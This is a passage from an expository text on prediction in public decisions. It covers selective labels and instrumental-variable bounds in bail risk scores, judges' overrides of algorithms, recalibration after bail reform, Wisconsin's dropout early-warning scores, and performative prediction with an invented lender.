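| Detained people are like those the first judge released | 10% |
| Nothing about detained people, using the first judge's records | 6–46% |
| Nothing about detained people, using both judges' records and random assignment | 12–32% |
| The failure rate among released people rises in a straight line with the release rate | 20% |
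| The extra people whom the lenient judge releases are typical of all 100 | 30% |

The first judge's records contain 6 failures and 40 unknown outcomes, so the total number of failures if every defendant had been released is between 6 and 46. The lenient judge's records contain 12 failures and 20 unknown outcomes, which gives a narrower range of 12 to 32. These are the narrowest ranges certain to contain the true totals.

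If the failure rate is 10% when a judge releases 60% of people and 15% when a judge releases 80%, the straight-line method predicts a rate of 20% when everyone is released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) also used the random assignment of New York judges to estimate average risk separately for white and Black defendants. They needed these averages because a gap in release rates could reflect a gap in risk. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the release decisions.

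The last row treats the judge as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give the general formula. Let D be 1 for people who are released and 0 for everyone else, and let Z stand for the judge. Among people with features X,

E[Y(release) | X] = Cov(D × Y, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

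where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities vary together. With two judges this is simply the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases, or (12 − 6)/(80 − 60) = 30%. The formula is correct only if a judge's effect on someone's chance of release is unrelated to that person's risk. In the example it isn't, because the 20 extra people whom the lenient judge releases are riskier than average.

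Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong for most uses, so they also derive the tightest possible bounds on each person's risk. They then show how to train a model that performs as well as possible in the worst case within those bounds. Earlier work on selective labels, including contraction, had mostly evaluated existing models.

Bounds can show which of two algorithms is more accurate even when the accuracy of each is uncertain. If both would detain the same person, that person's missing outcome adds the same error to each and cancels out of the comparison. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, take on the harder task of comparing one algorithm with every possible alternative. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups, such as two races, and fairness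 by how similar the groups' release rates are. Their method checks whether any set of missing outcomes could make the current algorithm impossible to beat on these measures. If none could, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the detained people would have done.

That could matter in law, for example in American employment cases, where a hiring procedure that disadvantages one group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well. But the October 2026 draft is theoretical, and applications to real data are still to come.

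### Which judges know better than the score?

When a judge jails a defendant with a low risk score and frees one with a high score, she may have made a mistake, or she may know something that the records leave out. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when data can distinguish these explanations. The test is whether *any* private information could justify the judge's decisions.

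For example, a judge might release people from a high-scoring group, 50% of whom then fail to appear. She might also detain people from a low-scoring group, when the records of more lenient judges show that no more than 30% of them would have failed to appear. A judge who predicted accurately and applied one standard would release everyone whose risk was below some cut-off and detain everyone above it. Here the cut-off would have to be at least 50% and at most 30%, which is impossible, so nothing she heard in court can explain her choices.

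A judge might apply different standards on purpose, for example by being more lenient towards the young, so the test has to specify which characteristics may affect a judge's preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, ran the test with several lists of these characteristics on the 25 busiest judges in the New York data, who had heard 243,118 cases. At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about the risk of failing to appear. The share was at least 64% when the outcome also included new arrests. If a judge's preferences depend on something outside the lists, such as a defendant's family circumstances, the test could wrongly classify a preference as an error.

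Judges who made mistakes reacted too little to differences in risk. Rambachan and Ludwig found these judges' clearest errors only among defendants with very high or very low scores. Replacing these judges with a statistical rule improved the worst-case result for most of the weights the researchers gave to an unnecessary detention. For weights between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale, the rule matched the judges or did worse.

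Judges see the score and can ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrode an algorithm's advice. The researchers compared the rate of misconduct (missed hearings and new arrests) among people each judge released with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the same share. Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers estimated their average risk by extrapolating across judges, much like the straight-line method above. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random.

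The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for people with similar records, so their advantage probably came from information outside the file. In a survey, they gave more weight than other judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race. The other judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

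If most judges add noise when they depart from the file, selective labels distort the data less, because detained people are not much riskier than released people with the same record. The true gap is usually smaller than the invented one between 10% and 40%. Kleinberg and colleagues found something similar in New York. They trained a model to imitate the judges' typical decisions, and releasing people in the order it gave produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. But an analyst can't assume that every judge adds noise.

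Even a trial of a risk score leaves some outcomes unobserved. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares judges' decisions in Wisconsin with and without recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score. Judges went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and when they required cash bail, nobody could observe what would have happened without it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on this work, attributes this problem to evaluating a new system with data collected under the old one.

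Randomisation can partly solve this problem. Suppose judges see the score in a random 1,000 cases and not in another 1,000, and release 700 people in each set. With the score, 600 of those released come back to court, and without it, 570 do. Because the cases were assigned at random, both sets contain about the same number of people who would come back if released, so about 30 fewer of them must be in jail in the set where judges saw the score. The court can therefore estimate how many unnecessary detentions the score prevented without learning what any particular detainee would have done.

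### Scores that outlive the system they came from

The missing outcome, Y(release), depends on what release involves. Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that bail reform changes what happens to people after release. Some defendants who miss court are running away, but others forget the date, can't leave work or don't know how to get there. Reminders, help with transport and supervision can therefore lower the risk, so Koepke and Robinson expect scores built on older records, the "zombie predictions" mentioned earlier, to overstate it.

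Pretrial risk scores are often built from old records. Virginia's first score used cases from July 1998 to June 1999, and Ohio's used cases from 2006 and 2007. In 2017 New York City's Criminal Justice Agency was building a new score from 2009–2015 data, which predated the city's expansion of supervised release beyond pilot areas in March 2016. Including older records gives developers a larger sample and therefore steadier estimates.

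Experiments show that reminders can considerably reduce missed court dates. Koepke and Robinson cite results from New York City, where a simple text message reduced failures to appear by 21% and a more informative one by 26%. They also cite an experiment in 14 Nebraska counties in which postcards reduced failures to appear, most of all when they mentioned the penalties for not appearing. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (2023) reports a randomised trial of text messages with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. There, 10–15% of clients' court dates ended in a warrant for non-appearance, and nearly a third of clients received at least one such warrant during 2022. The same client would therefore get very different risk scores for missing the next hearing and for missing any hearing.

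Some larger estimates rest on weaker evidence. In Jefferson County, Colorado, 92% of defendants who answered a reminder call came to court, compared with 73% of those whom callers couldn't reach. But people who answer the phone probably have more settled lives, and might have come to court more often even without the call. Uptrust, a company that sells text reminders, claims an 80% reduction in missed court dates.

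If New York's texts had worked equally well on the defendants in the Kleinberg study, their failure rate would have fallen from 15.2% to between 11% and 12%. That is proportionally about the same as the 24.7% fall from re-ranking. The effect of the texts was measured in an experiment, whereas the re-ranking figure comes from a simulation that assumed judges always followed the algorithm. The people in the two studies may have differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, a city that looked only for better predictions could overlook a cheap way to reduce the failures it was predicting.

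### Does a fall in risk spoil the score?

Suppose reminders cut everyone's risk by 25%. A defendant whose old score was 40% now has a risk of 30%, and one whose score was 20% now has a risk of 15%. The order of risk stays the same, so a court that always releases the safest 80% of defendants would make the same choices as before. But a court that uses the old scores to detain anyone with a risk of 20% or more would now detain people whose risk is as low as 15%. To keep its 20% threshold, it would need to raise the cut-off on the old score to about 27% (20% divided by 0.75).

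Reminders are unlikely to help everyone equally. They might cut a forgetful defendant's risk of missing court from 30% to 15%, while the risk for someone planning to flee stays at 25%. The old score would still rank the forgetful defendant as the higher risk. Koepke and Robinson suggest that text messages may particularly help poorer defendants, whose housing may be too unstable for postcards to reach them.

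The main data come from the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool, released in 2012, which sorts defendants into four risk categories. The table compares the tool's predictions with the outcomes of released defendants in two places in 2014, the year after Colorado passed a major bail reform.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear, predicted | 5% | 15% | 23% | 49% |
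| Failure to appear, Denver | 5% | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Failure to appear, Mesa | 7% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| New offence, predicted | 9% | 20% | 31% | 42% |
| New offence, Denver | 4% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| New offence, Mesa | 11% | 21% | 25% | 28% |

The ranking held in both places, with each rate rising from category 1 to category 4. The fall in new offences in Denver was close to uniform, as the rate in every category was between a third and a half of the predicted rate. Failures to appear changed less evenly, falling by more than half in category 4 but staying the same or rising in category 1. The Public Safety Assessment shows a milder version of this pattern. A later check found a failure rate of 30% in its highest category, where 40% was predicted, and 12% in its lowest, where 10% was predicted.

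The scores clearly overstated the risk of people in the top categories, but reform may not have been the reason. Denver's failure rate in category 4 was already down to 20% in 2013, and the governor signed the reform only in May of that year. Denver also placed about a fifth of its defendants in category 4, when the developers had expected 8%, so the category may have contained a different mix of people. Extreme predictions often turn out too extreme on new data even if nothing else has changed. These rates also cover only people who were released, so if judges detained the riskiest people in category 4, the rates would understate the risk of the category as a whole.

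This last possibility complicates the argument about zombie predictions. Bail reform usually aims to release more people, including some whom judges would once have jailed, and selective labels can make old scores too low for them. In the example of the 100 defendants, the old data show a failure rate of 10%. If the court now releases everyone and reminders cut their risk by 25%, the rate will be 16.5% (three-quarters of 22%), so the old figure still understates the risk. Whether an outdated score is too high or too low depends on whether ignoring the reminders or relying on selective labels causes the larger error.

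Ending money bail could also raise or lower risk. Koepke and Robinson cite research on Harris County, Texas, which found that detention makes people more likely to face new charges later. Old records include many people who spent days or weeks in jail before they could pay, so scores based on those records may overstate the risk of new offences for people who now go home at once. But people released without paying have no deposit to lose by missing court. There is therefore more reason to expect old scores to overstate the risk of new offences than the risk of failure to appear.

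A score that is too high can also raise the risk it predicts. Koepke and Robinson cite several studies in which low-risk defendants did worse when courts attached conditions to their release. If a score wrongly puts such defendants in a higher category, courts may impose more conditions on them, and the extra failures that follow would make the score look more accurate than it was.

### Recalibration and its limits

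Koepke and Robinson, who do not object to prediction itself, want courts to use recent, local data, keep comparing predictions with outcomes, and update any score that has become inaccurate. The simplest update is *recalibration*, which keeps the categories and replaces the predicted rate for each with the rate the court now observes. In Denver, recalibration would lower the predicted risk of failing to appear for category 4 from 49% to 23%. Judges could then see that more than three-quarters of the released people in the "highest risk" category had come to court.

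Recalibration fixes the thresholds if the model still ranks defendants correctly by risk. If reminders have changed that ranking, the court has to refit the whole model, and it may have too little recent local data to do so. A county with 1,800 cases and 8% of its defendants in the top category has only 144 people in that category, so an observed failure rate of 20% would have a standard error of about three percentage points. A court that can't wait for more cases could multiply its old predictions by the effect measured in a trial, as researchers did with statins. It would have to assume that reminders work as well in its own county as they did in the trial.

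New data still lack outcomes for detained defendants. If Denver's judges still detain the people in category 4 who worry them most, the recalibrated 23% describes only the people they release. The court would need to combine recent data with one of the methods for selective labels, such as bounds from its most lenient judges. If the court later stopped sending reminders, the recalibrated score would be too low.

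New data also cannot determine how much risk a court should accept. The table that turns a score into a recommendation sets the tradeoff between a defendant's freedom and the chance of a missed hearing. Koepke and Robinson call this table a decision-making framework and want the public to have a say in it. A court that corrects its risk estimates but keeps a harsh framework may detain as many people as before.

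*Deterrence Effects* explains that a 2020 New York law made most defendants ineligible for money bail or detention, so judges now decide only whether to supervise them after release. The court can observe for nearly all of these defendants whether they come back, which removes most of the selective labels problem. But the records now mix supervised and unsupervised defendants, much as the invented hospital's records mixed treated and untreated patients.

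## Wisconsin's early warnings of school dropout

In 2012 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction began estimating every middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. About nine in ten do, and the department hoped that schools would use its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to find the others while there was still time to help them. The scores ranked students well, but it isn't clear that they raised the graduation rate. Past treatment distorted the forecasts in the hospital cases, but Wisconsin's schools would have had a problem even with undistorted forecasts, because a school can know who will probably drop out without knowing whom it can help, or how.

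### The score and the three labels

The system covered students in grades 6 to 9, most of them aged 11 to 15. It combined more than 40 facts about each student, such as attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test results and the make-up of their school. Its models learned from the five most recent year groups old enough to have finished high school. For eighth-graders in 2020–21, these were the eighth-graders of 2011–12 to 2015–16.

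The score runs from 0 to 100. The department explains on its page *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* that a student with a score of 60 resembles earlier students who graduated on time 60% of the time. The score is a status-quo prediction of on-time graduation, so it counts a student who needs a fifth year of high school the same as one who leaves for good.

The department sorted students into three risk groups using a cutoff score of 78.5 and a margin of error for each student's score, which was nearly always about 3 points. It labeled students "high risk" if their score plus the margin was below the cutoff, and "low risk" if their score minus the margin was above it. Everyone else, with scores from about 75.5 to 81.5, was "moderate risk". About 11% of students were labeled high risk and 6% moderate risk.

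The department advised schools to look at high-risk students first, but did not require it. It called the score a "starting point for inquiry", and in a fact sheet, *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, compared it to a car's "check engine" light. Schools also saw separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results. In *Early Warning Systems*, the department gives the example of a school choosing a programme to improve attendance for a high-risk student who has low attendance.

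Schools had to decide for themselves how to act on the scores. Liu and colleagues report that schools had no prescriptive guidelines, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) describes an unpublished study of middle-school principals, which found that the link between the scores and any help was weaker than it could be.

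### How well the scores ranked students

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the eighth-grade risk scores of about 215,000 students with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of students rated low-risk did, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those rated high-risk. The scores had an AUC of 0.80.

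Earlier work on the system had led the researchers to expect an AUC of 0.86. When Perdomo and colleagues fitted a new model to the same year groups, using the same features, it reached that figure, so graduation was still about as predictable as before. The department's older training data are therefore a likelier cause of the drop than warnings that worked. Effective warnings can lower an AUC, as with the hospital models, but they probably didn't do so here.

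The scores were badly calibrated. Students at every score level graduated more often than predicted, and the size of the error differed between groups. White students with scores of about 35 graduated 80% of the time, as did non-White students with scores of about 60. A school that started with the lowest-scoring students would have reached these White students first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate.

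### Students on either side of the line

If the high-risk label brought effective help, it should have raised students' chances of graduating. Comparing high-risk students with everyone else can't show whether it did, because the high-risk students were already more likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues instead used *regression discontinuity*, which compares only people close to a cut-off.

Let u be a student's score plus the margin of error. A student with u = 78.4 gets the high-risk label and a student with u = 78.6 gets the moderate one, though the two are otherwise almost alike. The researchers took students within one point of 78.5, fitted a straight line to the graduation outcomes on each side, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. If Y is 1 for students who graduate on time and 0 for everyone else, the gap estimates

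E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 78.5]

This method assumes only that students' chances under each label change smoothly with u, so any sudden jump at 78.5 must come from the label. It doesn't require a record of every confounder. The assumption would fail if, for example, staff could move favoured students across the threshold. The researchers found no bunching of students on one side, and students just above and just below had similar attendance, family incomes and racial backgrounds.

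They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the interval includes zero, and the estimate fell to 2.4 points when the researchers included students up to two points from the line. They estimated that the moderate label raised the chance by 2.2 points compared with the low label, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

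The main comparison included 1,888 students. Reliably detecting an effect of about 5 points would take roughly four times as many. Randomised trials elsewhere give little reason to expect a large effect. Perdomo and colleagues cite a trial in 73 Midwestern schools, where an early warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

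Even a precise estimate would have applied only to students near the cutoff. Students with a score of 30 always got the high-risk label, so overlap fails, meaning there were no unlabeled students with that score to compare them with. The label might help these students more than those near the cutoff, because they have more room to improve. It might also help them less, if their problems are too serious for the school to address.

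The comparison also measures the effect of a label, not of tutoring or any other help. If schools gave moderate-risk and high-risk students the same excellent help, or no help at all, the gap at the line would be zero. The department let schools choose their own cut-offs, which would also shrink the gap at 78.5. Conversely, the gap could overstate the benefit if a student just below the line took the last tutoring place from a student just above it. The estimate would then count both the first student's gain and the second student's loss as benefit, although the school as a whole might be no better off.

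### Two students with the same risk

Suppose Rosa and Dan would each have a 40% risk of not finishing on time if the school did nothing. Rosa has fallen behind in maths. Dan works evening shifts to support his family and sleeps through his morning classes.

| Risk of not finishing on time | Rosa | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 40% | 40% |
| Weekly tutoring | 15% | 40% |
| A later timetable | 40% | 20% |

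The school has no reason to treat Rosa and Dan differently based on their risk scores, but tutoring would not help Dan and a later timetable would not help Rosa. A third student, Kim, has a risk of 25%, which tutoring would cut to 10%. If the school has two tutoring places and gives them to the students with the highest risk, they go to Rosa and Dan. Dan's risk stays the same, and Kim misses a reduction of 15 percentage points.

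Correcting the forecast for past treatment, as researchers did for statins, would not solve the problem, because 40% is already each student's risk without help. The school needs to know how much each kind of help would change that risk. Even predictions under intervention could fail to distinguish Rosa from Dan if their records looked the same. Both would then have the average predicted risk with tutoring, 27.5%. A counsellor could learn more by asking Dan why he is tired.

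To estimate the benefit of tutoring, the state would have needed to know who received it. Clune and Knowles proposed a dashboard where schools could enter the help they assigned to each student. Those records would have helped, but the estimate would still have been confounded unless some schools allocated tutoring places at random.

Differences in benefit are also much harder to measure than risk. The state could estimate risk from the graduation outcomes of about 215,000 students, but the interval for the average effect of the high-risk label was nearly 14 points wide. If the researchers had split the 1,888 students into two equal groups and compared the effects, the interval for the difference would have been about 27 points wide.

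### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual risk scores. They trained one model on everything about each student and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, local incomes and spending per pupil. They tested both on about 40,000 other students. Of the 11% whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% whom the school-and-district model rated most at risk.

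The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that this would not change how many more students graduate. Suppose help raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. Each list contains about 4,400 students, so helping everyone on either list would produce about 220 more graduates. The extra accuracy would matter only if the cruder list included many students who were almost certain to graduate anyway, but by the full model's estimate, nobody on that list had more than an 85% chance of graduating.

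This argument holds only if the benefit is the same at every level of risk below that ceiling. If the help instead prevented one in eight failures to graduate, it would produce about 215 extra graduates from the full model's list and 176 from the school-and-district list. The comparison at the 78.5 line can't show which assumption is right, because it doesn't measure the effect on students with much lower scores. The school-and-district list could even produce more extra graduates than the full model's. Its students had better attendance (91% against 88%) and higher test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that they may respond better to help because they are closer to graduating.

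Choosing by school would miss some students, since about 10% of those in the test were not on the school-and-district list even though the full model put their chance of graduating below 90%. But this approach needs less personal data and allows help that can't be given to one student alone, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. The approach works there because rich and poor students mostly attend different schools, and the researchers caution against applying it to places with a different make-up, such as New York City.

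### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to systems like DEWS. They use *predictive optimization* to mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including Navigate, a commercial tool for predicting dropout.

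Their first objection is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. In their example, two students are both likely to drop out, one because of a planned move to another city and the other because of poor results. Dropout prevention would help the first student much less. They also argue that a focus on prediction narrows the choice of remedies, because officials come to prefer those that can be assigned using each person's score. In Wisconsin, that would mean favoring tutoring for selected students over better funding for schools.

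Developers could instead estimate the effects of help directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that methods for this exist but point out that they need further assumptions or new data, often specific to one place, and can take years to produce results. A vendor using them could no longer promise a cheap model that works anywhere. The paper's other objections include poor proxies for the real goal, unequal errors between groups and the difficulty of appealing against a score. Because these problems recur, Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to justify each one.

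The evidence from Wisconsin supports some of this. The scores put White students ahead of non-White students with the same chance of graduating, and after almost a decade nobody could show that the labels had helped. The evidence fits less well with their argument that social outcomes are hard to predict, since the scores did separate students into groups with very different graduation rates. But facts about schools and districts accounted for most of that separation, which is consistent with research they cite showing that models often do little better than a forecast from a person's circumstances.

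Wang and colleagues accept that the standard should depend on the stakes. A system that hands out opportunities needs less justification than one that imposes burdens, so a score that brings a student tutoring is easier to defend than one that keeps a defendant in jail. The standard should also depend on whether a better alternative exists. One alternative is to choose schools instead of students, which falls outside their definition because it makes no decision about an individual. Another of their suggestions is a partial lottery, which picks at random among people who meet a minimum requirement. If Wisconsin's schools had allocated tutoring by lottery among high-risk students, they would also have run the randomised trial they needed to find out whether tutoring worked.

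### When risk is a reasonable guide

Sometimes a school has good reason to start with the students at highest risk. It may believe it owes most to those who are worst off, even if others would gain more from the same help. On that view, Dan comes before Kim. But tutoring doesn't work for Dan, so his greater need is a reason to find other help that works for him.

A student's risk of not graduating on time also limits how much they can gain from help. In Wisconsin, 97% of low-risk students graduate on time anyway, so tutoring all of them could raise that rate by at most 3 points. A risk score is therefore much more useful for ruling out students who would gain little from help than for choosing among the rest.

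Choosing among them by risk works if benefit rises with risk. Write the benefit of tutoring as

benefit = risk without tutoring × share of that risk which tutoring removes

If tutoring removes a quarter of everyone's risk, ranking students by risk also ranks them by benefit. The two rankings can still match if the share varies. A student with a 60% risk gains more than one with a 30% risk as long as the share of risk that tutoring removes for the first student is more than half the share it removes for the second. This may well be true for a mild problem that varies only in degree, such as falling behind in maths, but it fails when high-risk students tend to have a different kind of problem, as Dan does.

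Wisconsin's data provide little evidence on whether benefit rises with risk. The estimated effect was larger at the boundary of the high-risk label (4.8 points) than at the boundary of the moderate one (2.2 points), which would fit that pattern. But the two boundaries are only about 6 points apart on the scale, they involve different labels, and both intervals include zero.

A school that ranks students by risk should at least use their risk of dropping out without help, just as a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin should use the patient's risk without the drug. In *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue that when predictions are used to decide who gets a resource, the right target is usually a counterfactual outcome of this kind.

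The case for DEWS is strongest if the score leads only to a conversation. Talking to a student takes little time, and it is more likely to uncover a serious problem if the student's risk is high. A counsellor who talks to both Rosa and Dan can then offer them different help. Wang and colleagues' objection is stronger against a school that sends every student labelled high-risk to the same programme. Without records of what schools did after reading the scores, nobody can say which response was more common in Wisconsin. On 12 October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores while it looked for tools that would better meet schools' needs, and told districts to keep using their own data to guide help for students.

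## A lender whose predictions change who defaults

A lender's prediction that an applicant will default can make default more likely. If its model gives the applicant a high risk, the lender charges more interest, which raises the monthly payments and makes them harder to keep up. Wisconsin's schools hoped their warnings would have the opposite effect, because a student who got help in time might graduate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the lending example to introduce a mathematical theory of predictions that change their own outcomes. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences such as "I apologise", in which saying the words is the act.

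In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues describe two ways a lender's model can change its own data. It can raise the risk of default through the interest rate, and it can lead applicants to change whatever it rewards, such as their payment patterns, without becoming less likely to default. The effect of interest rates is easier to study because only the applicants' outcomes change, not their recorded features. Kim and Perdomo call such cases *outcome performativity* in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022).

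### An invented lender

Suppose a lender's applicants all look the same on paper. At the lowest interest rate, 10% of them would default. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add half a point to the true risk. If p is the predicted default rate, then

actual default rate = 0.10 + 0.5 × p

The lender starts by predicting no defaults and charging everyone the lowest rate, and 10% of borrowers default. It retrains its model on those records, predicts 10% and raises its rates, so 15% default. The next model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The predictions keep rising by smaller and smaller steps until they settle at 20%, where the default rate matches the prediction (0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20).

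At that point the model is perfectly calibrated, and retraining would not change it. An auditor who compared its predictions with the outcomes would find no fault, even though the higher rates caused half of the defaults.

Four definitions from Perdomo and colleagues describe this situation. Let θ stand for a model (here, just the number p) and Z for a person's features and outcome.

- The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the mix of features and outcomes that results when the lender uses model θ.
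- The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own use produces, or PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ).
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data it produces.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, with every model judged on the data that it would itself produce.

The prediction of 20% is stable. To find the optimal one, take squared error as the loss and write q for the actual default rate. A borrower who defaults adds (1 − p)² to the loss and one who repays adds p², so the expected loss is

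q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.10 + 0.30p

after substituting q = 0.10 + 0.5p. The loss is lowest when the lender predicts zero, even though 10% of borrowers then default.

The table compares three predictions. Its last column assumes that defaulters repay nothing and that the lender sets its interest rate so that, if the prediction is right, it breaks even.

| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Expected squared error | Lender's result per $100 lent |
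|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | −$10.00 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.13 | −$5.56 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 | $0 |

A wrong forecast can have a lower squared error than a correct one because the error has two parts. One is the squared gap between the forecast and the actual default rate, q. The other, q(1 − q), is the uncertainty about which borrowers will default. Predicting zero adds a squared gap of 0.10² = 0.01 but cuts the uncertainty from 0.16 to 0.09, because rare events are easier to predict.

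Borrowers do best under the least accurate of the three forecasts, while the lender needs the accurate one to cover its costs. Researchers disagree about what a forecaster should do in such cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes one camp that sees performativity as a possible benefit and another that tries to cancel it out. It also reports Khosrowi's objections that the first approach can let people's values shape a model until nobody believes it, and that the second can throw away real benefits. A lender following the first approach, for example, would lose credibility if it announced a default rate of zero while expecting 10%.

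It could avoid the choice by forecasting the default rate at each interest rate separately and then deciding what to charge, as Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest. (Epidemic forecasters have tried something similar, as the next case shows.)

### Learning and steering

The lender would be unlikely to discover the lowest-loss prediction by studying its own records. Suppose it has settled at 20% and considers predicting zero instead. On its current records, in which 20% of borrowers default, predicting zero has an expected loss of 0.20, worse than the present 0.16. But if the lender actually predicted zero, interest rates and defaults would fall, and the loss would be 0.10.

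Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title as the 2020 paper, split performative risk to show this:

performative risk of the new model = its loss on current data + the change in its loss when the data shift

For the prediction of zero, the sum is 0.20 + (0.10 − 0.20) = 0.10. They call reducing the first term *learning* and reducing the second *steering*. Ordinary machine learning deals only with the first term. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never give anyone a reason to doubt it.

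Steering happened to reduce defaults here, but it can also hurt people. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, adapted here to lending with invented numbers. Two groups of the same size have default rates of 60% and 40% if the lender predicts 50% for everyone. For each percentage point that a group's prediction is above or below 50%, its true default rate moves 0.375 percentage points in the same direction.

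| | Group A, predicted | Group A, actual | Group B, predicted | Group B, actual | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 66% | 66% | 34% | 34% | 0.224 |
| Lowest-loss model | 90% | 75% | 10% | 25% | 0.210 |

The lowest-loss model exaggerates the difference between the groups. Using it widens the real difference, which makes it easier to tell who will default. The total number of defaults stays the same, but group A's rate rises from 66% to 75%. A lender that judged models only by squared error would choose this one, even if it measured the error on data collected after each model was put to use.

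A lender can train its model on a loss other than squared error. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* describes accuracy as potentially "a paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions, and notes that a loss can also reward favourable outcomes. For example, a lender could define its loss as the number of defaults. Training would then select a policy, and the model's output should not be read as an estimate of risk.

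### When retraining settles down

The first lender's predictions converged because each change in the prediction moved the default rate by only half as much. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

where the three symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. If the model's parameters change by some amount, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε times that amount. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the difference between the two rates.
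- β is the *smoothness* of the loss, a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, the least amount by which it curves upwards around its minimum.

For the lender, changing p by one point moves the default rate by half a point, so ε = 0.5. The loss is (Y − p)², whose slope with respect to p is 2(p − Y). That slope changes by 2 for each unit change in either p or Y, so β = 2. The curvature is also 2, so γ = 2. The condition holds, since 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.5.

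The same number gives the speed of convergence. After k rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the starting distance. The lender started 20 points away and halved the distance each round, to 10, 5 and then 2.5 points.

Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions does not hold. Suppose a school's students would all drop out without help and graduate with it, and the school helps everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%. If the model predicts 100% for every student, the school helps them all and they all graduate. The retrained model then predicts 0%, the school helps nobody, and everyone drops out. The predictions alternate between 100% and 0% forever, as in an abstract example by Perdomo and colleagues. The sensitivity condition fails because a tiny change in the prediction, from just below 50% to just above, changes every outcome. Real institutions often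 use cut-offs like this, including the 10% threshold for statins and the risk labels in Wisconsin, though their effects are much less drastic.

Convergence to a stable model doesn't guarantee a low performative risk. However, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is well behaved and the data react only weakly to predictions. If the lender's predictions had a fifth of their effect (0.1 instead of 0.5), the stable prediction would be about 11.1% and the optimal one 6.25%, a gap of about 5 points instead of 20.

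Retraining is also slow. A lender that makes three-year loans and waits for them to end before retraining needs 15 years of records to build a model within one point of the stable prediction. Interest rates and the economy would change during that time, but the basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Applicants may also take years to adjust to a new model. Kehrenberg and colleagues say they know of no solution to this delay when a lender has to learn from real deployments.

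### The older debate about public forecasts

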